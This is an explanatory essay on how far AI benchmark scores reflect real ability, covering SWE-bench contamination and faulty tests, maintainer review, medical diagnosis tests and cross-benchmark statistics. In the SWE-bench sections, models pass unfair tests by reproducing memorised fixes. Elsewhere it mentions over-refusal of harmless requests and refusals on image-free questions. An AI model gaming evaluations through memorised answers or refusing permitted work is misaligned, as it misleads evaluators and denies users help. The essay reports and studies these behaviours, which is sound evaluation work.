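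Four models, including GPT-5.1, scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of Verified. Renaming lowered scores the most. The same disguise didn't lower success rates on bugs from after the models' release, although the agents took more steps to solve them. This suggests that the disguise doesn't simply make every bug harder to fix. Familiarity with these projects therefore seems to have added roughly 6 to 14 points to those models' scores, and they kept the rest without it.

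### Tests that reject correct repairs

Faulty tests were lowering scores even as memorization raised them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified items that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each item. They found serious faults in the tests or the bug report in at least 59.4% of the items. Most of these faults would make the grader reject a correct repair.

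In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail that the report didn't mention. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs take account of type labels in the code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created, so a repair that works but uses another name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. A function in SymPy, a mathematics program, finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by a prime p. According to the bug report, it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so 0 should be included. But the original programmer fixed two other problems in the same change, and the tests check all three fixes. Models often fixed the problem they were told about but still failed the tests.

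About 82 items, or 16% of Verified, are flawed. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of it was faulty. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an honest solver could not score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Inside knowledge was available, however. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the accepted fix or the exact wording of the report for some items. Given only the identification number of the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the line numbers. (GPT-5 knew the answers while it asked, so a second model checked that it hadn't given away too much in the strongest cases.)

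Flawed tests make this knowledge more valuable, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue report didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

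Those 31 items are worth 6.2 points, and the best score on Verified had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in programming, and stopped reporting scores on it. That conclusion seems reasonable for the last few points, though proving it would require knowing how many of the 31 items earlier models had solved. The problem with these items is weak evidence about the much larger rise before that.

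OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its tests had found less sign of memorised answers there. In one eight-month period, the best score on Pro's public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's second audit, reports that 27.4% of the items were judged broken in a review led by AI agents, and 34.1% by human programmers. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

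Even if the best system passed every sound item, its score of 80.3% means it also passed at least a third of the broken 30%. Some of these items have tests that are too lenient and accept an incomplete repair, which the human reviewers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. In other cases, a model may have guessed the missing detail from the project's usual style or memorized it. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, no single adjustment would correct the 80.3% score.

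The grader for SWE-bench Verified can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the grader runs only the test files that the original fix changed. A repair can therefore pass even if it breaks something covered by another test file.

### What maintainers would accept

Before a change goes into a program, a maintainer has to accept it, even if it passes the tests. METR added maintainer review in a study published in March 2026. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the automatic grader. The changes covered 95 items and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

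Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their scores from the automatic grader. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but poor code quality was the worst problem in many more of the rejected changes.

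METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. Better instructions about a project's style might also have prevented many rejections. The review was somewhat artificial for the maintainers, who could not run their usual automatic checks. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

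The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR calls this weak evidence. The margin of error is large, and when METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and could easily have been chance.

METR also checked whether the grader had rejected correct repairs. Of the 296 changes, the grader had rejected 31, covering 27 items. The maintainers found a valid repair among these for only one item. Unfair tests look far more common in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose items that a strong model kept failing. A change that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons.

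### How much of the rise was programming ability

A deliberately harsh calculation reduces a score of 80% on Verified to 33%. It subtracts the 14 points that the most affected model gained from familiarity in Chen and colleagues' experiment, then halves the result because maintainers would reject about half of the passing repairs. The corrections come from different models and probably overlap, so the figure is only a rough guide. By comparison, Claude 2's uncorrected score on the original benchmark was 2%, or 6% when it was shown where to make the change.

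People's work preparing the items cannot explain a rise of that size, because later models got no more help from a given report than earlier ones did. The harness also became simpler over the same period. Models evidently became much better at finding and repairing small, well-described faults in established Python programs, which is close to what Brand and Denain said a very high score would show.

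The results are much less informative about larger or vaguer jobs. In *BenchChecker* (2026), 49 of the 61 bugs that models fixed needed changes to only one file. Of 25 unfixed bugs whose repairs the models had not seen before, 15 needed changes to several files, and none of the reports suggested a solution. SWE-bench Verified contains few such bugs. It also has no items that require designing a new program or rewriting an old one, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can do either.

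## Medical diagnosis from written cases and from conversation

A SWE-bench report describes a bug that somebody has already noticed. Medical exam questions simplify the task even more, because their writers choose which findings to mention and list the possible diagnoses. AI models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. To find out how far those scores carry over to a doctor's job, researchers have changed the questions or made the models gather the facts themselves.

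Here is an invented exam question:

> A 41-year-old woman has had headaches and nausea for a week. They are worst in the evening, and they stopped while she spent a weekend at her sister's. Her husband has headaches too. Their house has an old gas boiler. What is the most likely cause?
> (A) Migraine (B) Carbon monoxide poisoning (C) Meningitis (D) A brain tumour

The answer is B, because a faulty boiler can fill a house with carbon monoxide. In a consulting room, the same woman might say only that she keeps getting headaches, work has been stressful and she probably needs new glasses. The doctor has to think to ask whether the headaches stop when she is away and whether anyone else at home has them, and then order a blood test for carbon monoxide, since the usual fingertip sensor can give a normal reading.

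A medical student could answer the written version of the case almost immediately. Someone has already picked out the relevant facts, as in Brooks's banana puzzle and as doctors did for MYCIN.

### Changing the exam

A simple way to alter the headache question is to replace option B with "None of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "none" was now the right answer in 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in both their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step. The table shows results for three of the models.

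| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

The other three models lost between 18 and 25 questions each. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both forms, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered form is harder, because a model can succeed on the original by recognising the right answer, whereas on the altered form it has to be confident enough to reject every diagnosis listed. No doctors took the altered test, so it isn't clear how many questions they would have lost.

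Comparing the models avoids some of this difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered eight more questions correctly than Llama on the original form and 28 more on the altered one. The original test therefore understated the stronger model's lead, as was also the case with GSM-NoOp, which added irrelevant clauses to the questions.

Other exam questions come with a scan or a photograph. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, tested six models on such questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the images. These are the results for three of them:

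| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

On the JAMA questions, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 16.7 points with the images and by 14.0 points without them, so most of its advantage had little to do with reading images. That advantage may still reflect better medical knowledge, because a doctor can often guess what the photograph shows from a good description of the patient. This comparison doesn't work for the NEJM questions, because GPT-4o often refused to answer them when the image was missing.

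Gu and colleagues then picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Some consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, well above the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. The original options must therefore have helped, either because GPT-5 had seen the questions in training or because the options together hinted at the answer. With the image, the same replacement raised its score by about 25 points, to 90.9%.

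In another test, the researchers replaced each image with one that matched a previously wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score on 40 such questions fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it still followed the new image about half the time. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that GPT-5 relied on learned pairs of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. They also report that newer models did modestly better than older ones even in the hardest tests.

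### Conversations and what users leave out

Tests that change the answer options or the image still don't require the model to interview the patient. In CRAFT-MD, a test described by Harvard Medical School, the model has to do the interview. The researchers took 2,000 written cases covering common conditions and 12 medical specialties. For each case, a second AI system played the patient and answered the model's questions in everyday language, and a third graded the diagnosis. Human experts then reviewed the results.

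All four models tested in CRAFT-MD, including GPT-4, had trouble asking the right questions, which made their diagnoses worse. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports that accuracy also fell when researchers turned neurosurgery exam questions into conversations, some with simulated patients who were not fully conscious. If Brooks is right, we should expect such drops. But the models in CRAFT-MD are now old, and newer ones have done much better at gathering facts.

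A simulated patient is also easier to talk to than many real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial at Oxford in which Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public on ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.)

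| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The errors in the two columns seem to have different sources. Models could nearly always name a relevant condition from the full text, so the 60-point drop when people used them came from the conversation or from how people interpreted it. When choosing what to do, the models were right only 56.3% of the time even with the full text, and accuracy fell by about another 12 points when a person was involved, so most of that shortfall came from the models.

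The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or wrong information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading information in return. Someone with the headaches in the invented case might type "bad headaches and feeling sick" and not mention the weekend away, because it doesn't seem medical. A user who gets several suggestions also has to recognise the right one.

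Patients often don't know which facts matter, so doctors are trained to ask for them. If a chatbot answers a vague first message without asking any questions, the missing information is partly the fault of the chatbot's design.

Better interviewing seems achievable. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises eight studies that compared AI with doctors. In one, a Google model with further training held text conversations with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Its first diagnosis was right in 78% of them, against 66% for 20 primary care physicians, who were not used to consulting by text. The actors presumably answered what they were asked, so they were probably easier to interview than the Oxford participants. The trials also used different models and cases, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results came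 from the interviewer.

### Fifty doctors and one prompt

Doctors know what to tell a chatbot, but they may not benefit much from using one either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

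The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them. The researchers had also replaced telltale terms such as "livedo reticularis" with plain descriptions such as "purple, red, lacy rash".

Roitblat objects that results like this depend partly on a carefully written prompt. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds, and they suggest that it may explain why the model alone did better than doctors who used the model. But they used the same wording for all six cases, so it could not have contained a diagnosis. It could have helped GPT-4 fill in the answer grid thoroughly, which matters when graders give points for every relevant finding. The trial did not test a plain prompt for comparison,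 so nobody knows how many of the 92 points depended on the wording.

The case summaries seem to me to have helped more than the prompt did. Clinicians had already collected the history, examination and laboratory results and put them on one page. Goh and colleagues say this was a practical way to isolate diagnostic reasoning, but it doesn't test interviewing or data collection.

### A case that answers questions

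Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had to collect that information itself. The company published its results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard NEJM cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

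*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers. It has the complete case file, including the diagnosis, but gives out only what a doctor could learn from that particular question or test. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the doctor has to name the test. At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" if the file didn't contain a result, which gave the doctor a clue that the original physicians had not pursued that line of investigation. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508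 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct. The researchers also add up the price of the tests, plus $300 per visit, because a system could otherwise score well by ordering every test.

MAI-DxO is a harness that has an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) adds that the system updates its hypotheses and plans after each result.

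The 2025 version reported the models' results with and without this panel. The minimal prompt contained only instructions to ask questions and order tests, and the format for doing so.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
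| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and cut the cost by 40%. Replacing GPT-4o with o3, without the panel, raised accuracy by 29 points. Across models, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* study also came from stronger underlying models.

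This weakens Roitblat's objection, at least for newer models. With only a few lines of instructions, o3 diagnosed nearly four fifths of the cases correctly, and adding physicians' advice on how to run a panel mostly lowered the cost of diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the minimal prompt, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

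The models may have memorised the cases, which were published between 2017 and 2025. To check for this, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden while they developed the system. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest. The check may not apply to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which gave the best results in 2026, because they may have trained on later data.

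The system's lead over physicians is less impressive than it looks from the percentages, because all 21 physicians in the 2025 version were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The *Science* study did not include specialist teams either. On the emergency cases, which are closer to what a generalist sees, the system's lead fell from 47 points to 33. That is still a large lead on a task where the system had to decide what to ask.

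### Errors with the full case available

Some failures remain even if the model has all the facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The 31 models tested made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's exam scores predicted its safety only moderately well. SCT-Bench, another benchmark, has 750 questions on how a new and perhaps conflicting finding should change a doctor's opinion. Models with almost perfect exam scores can do poorly on it. M3 Global Research mentions a 2026 study in which models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early, the same mistake o3 made over the hand sanitiser.

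Choosing a treatment or the next step was once much harder for models than naming a disease, but this has changed quickly. In a trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 scored 43.7% on such decisions, and physicians working without it scored 35.7%. In a later study, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. Physicians scored about the same in both studies, so the questions were probably about equally hard, and easier cases are unlikely to explain the newer model's gain.

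### What a simulated patient leaves out

The Microsoft simulation removes the list of options and makes the system ask for most of the facts, but a person still chose how each case begins. One opening describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, and includes an unusually high share of red cells in his blood, 56.9%, which somebody selected from all his results. The Gatekeeper also replies in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget details, ramble or be too embarrassed to mention drinking hand sanitiser.

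Every NEJM case also has a diagnosis worth publishing. No patient was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. In an ordinary clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause, a system inclined to diagnose rare diseases could do harm by ordering tests. The simulation includes the price of those tests, but not the pain, the risk or the wait for results.

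Records of real patients restore some of this. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the information available about past emergency patients at three moments, from arrival to admission. In the 76 cases covered by *Nature Medicine*'s summary, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 67.1% of the time on arrival, when doctors know least, and the physicians did so 55.3% of the time. The difference is nine patients, so chance may have contributed. The model had only text, and hospital staff had already decided what to write down.

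In a study of 574 past emergency cases, AI systems requested information from a simulated hospital record. On the 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, AI got 87.8% right and the physicians 78.1%. AI also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. But the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and software wrote the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know what was wrong, so the simulated patients may have been unusually good at mentioning relevant details.

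Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but had not given a start date by late October 2026. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This design would test whether the system can interview people who don't know which facts are important. It would not show whether patients get better sooner, which would require a trial comparing the health of patients treated with and without the system.

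## What scores on many benchmarks have in common

AI models that do well on one kind of benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tasks seem as different as diagnosing a patient, repairing a program and solving a grid puzzle. This is the main statistical reason to think that higher scores reflect more capable machines. A shortcut in one test, or training aimed at that test, should raise scores on it but not on unrelated tests that other people wrote later.

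Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The median for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different fields.

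Epoch warns that such figures depend on which models are compared. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, will score higher than GPT-2 XL, from 2019, on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only models released within a short period.

### One ability score for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which resembles a way of comparing students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

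expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

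Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. The formula then predicts these scores:

| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
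| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 20-point rise in ability adds 36 points on WeirdML and 68 on ARC-AGI. A large gain on one benchmark may therefore come from how steeply its scores rise with ability, and ability may have improved a lot even where the gain is small.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but theirs predicts scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they fitted the formula to the same scores.

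METR's "time horizon" offers a more independent comparison. METR estimates the task length, measured by how long a person takes, beyond which a model's success rate falls below a set level. The index explained 85% of the variation in these time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. Pooling many flawed tests thus seems to give a better measure than most of them give separately.

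The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which also discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper. The index's results still depend on which benchmarks people make. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

### Rankings that survive when scores fall

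Image recognition provides an older example of scores changing while rankings hold. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same ImageNet test for years, so some of their progress might have been specific to that test. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure and retested the classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed almost the same.

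Gains on the old test went with slightly larger gains on the new test. If the newer classifiers had improved by fitting the old photographs, they should have lost most of their lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. The progress was real, although the original scores overstated how well the classifiers would do on fresh images.

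Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues from such results that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if their scores do not carry over to new data. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

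Hardt is less confident about rankings of today's models. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same labelled photographs, but language model developers choose their own training data. Hardt, Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner argued in their paper on training on the test task that one model may rank above another because it has had more practice on the kind of task being tested. GSM1k, the freshly written copy of a school mathematics test, showed this on a small scale, since scores fell much more for some model families than for others.

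Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) says this makes comparisons more consistent, but that the choice of practice material can substantially change a model's results on reasoning tasks. MMLU's own practice set, for instance, focuses on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. For medical decisions, experts would have to write the practice questions, which is expensive. The paper proposes a form of practice that needs no separate training set.

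Even a sound ranking of models does not show which ability they differ in. A benchmark that its makers call a test of logic could correctly rank the models by reading skill instead.

### Tests of the same ability and of different ones

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different abilities discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checks 56 benchmarks for both, using 53 models from 31 families.

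The researchers labelled each benchmark with the ability or property its makers said it measured. Seventeen covered reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation, and the other 39 covered safety properties, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

Models ranked similarly across the capability benchmarks, but the similarity was too broad to separate one ability from another. They ranked about as similarly on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as on two reasoning benchmarks. The only exception was summarisation, where models ranked differently.

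Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first from one ability score covering both benchmarks and then from a separate score for each. They measured the accuracy of these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved accuracy by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, a reasoning test differed no more from a knowledge test than from another reasoning test.

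The same method does find a difference where one clearly exists. Some benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and scoring the two kinds separately improved the predictions by 0.062.

A higher score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore decent evidence that a model has improved, but weak evidence that its *reasoning* in particular has improved. The labels were also broad, and two careful tests might give different results because they measure different kinds of reasoning. Desai and colleagues did not control for the models' overall ability before making these comparisons, so a strong general factor could be hiding smaller differences between the benchmarks. The results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released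 after.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs of benchmarks produced unrelated or opposite rankings. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several properties that need not be correlated.

### When the format matters more than the subject

Some benchmarks ranked models similarly because they had been built in the same way. The bias benchmark BBQ has separate questions about gender and race. Model rankings on these two sets of questions were more alike than rankings on BBQ's gender questions and another benchmark's gender questions. If the tests mainly measured gender bias and racial bias, the two sets of gender questions should have produced the more similar rankings.

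Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used different scoring formats: multiple choice, written answers checked against a stored answer, and written answers judged by a language model. They estimated that a shared format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, twice as much as a shared subject did (0.138). When they distinguished only between tests judged by a language model and all the others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer raised the correlation.

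The main division was between tests that used a language model as judge and tests that did not. Multiple-choice tests and tests that checked written answers against a stored answer did not form clearly separate groups, which narrows the finding.

BBQ also shows how a gain can be real but mislabelled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may have reasoned badly. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A developer who improved a model's reasoning could therefore raise its BBQ score and report the gain as a reduction in bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that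 companies publish with a new model.

### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and companies use them when deciding which model to buy. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything a general score would miss. The data came from a leaderboard whose operator runs every model in the same harness. The leaderboard had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

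Zhu first looked at which benchmarks rise and fall together. The usual method, factor analysis, looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. If economic benchmarks measured a separate capability, they should have had their own factor after Zhu removed the trend over time. Using a rule fixed in advance, Zhu found only one factor, which all twelve benchmarks shared.

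In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77.1% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 80.8%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce, so by this test one number was not quite enough.

The tests give different results partly because they require different amounts of evidence. Under the factor rule, a second factor counts only if it is larger than one that random numbers would produce in a table of the same shape. The second factor reached only 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, but a factor that small can still slightly improve a prediction.

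They also address different questions. The three factors improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks too, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones, so the information that a single average misses is not specific to paid work. Because Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, the other three were still available for predicting it.

The improvement also depended on the prediction method. It appeared with linear formulas but reversed with decision-tree methods, although these predicted the economic scores less well overall. Zhu's results support publishing economic scores separately, but they do not show that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability.

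Earlier studies also disagree about the number of factors. Zhu cites one that found three factors across 29 models and another that found eight across 60, and explains that the count depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

A benchmark is little help in ranking the best models once they all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems possible. They studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

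Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but age still mattered when the researchers considered it together with other features. They suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed test. Models have also had longer to improve on older benchmarks, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

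Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, which is some evidence that leaked questions are not the main cause. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than others of similar age.

The finding that large tests saturate less is partly built into the way Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error, the amount by which chance would typically change that gap:

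saturation = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap produces a lower index. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91% on a test with 400 questions. The usual calculation makes this gap 2.2 standard errors, enough to count as a real difference. With the square root, 20, the gap is only 0.5 standard errors and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. On a test with 10,000 questions, the same two scores give an index of 0.29, which counts as low saturation.

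Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues stress, or that the test is too small to detect the remaining differences between them. Either way, correlations among the best models have to be measured on newer or harder benchmarks.

### What the common factor could be

Scores on different benchmarks may be correlated because bigger models do better on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tested this on 19 tasks, from spotting errors in sports statements to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after the study removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

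Model size is also an odd alternative to capability as an explanation for scores, because making a model bigger may be how developers make it more capable. Size would count against capability only if bigger models had memorised more answers without being able to do more. Computing power doesn't fully explain the gains either. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about sixfold a year, though their estimates vary widely across model families.

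Time can produce a common factor too. If children aged five to fifteen all took tests in spelling, arithmetic and geography, their scores would correlate strongly because older children have had more schooling. The correlations would be weaker within a single class. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was so wide that the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Zhu does not treat the effect of date as an error, because newer models really can do more, just as older children can.

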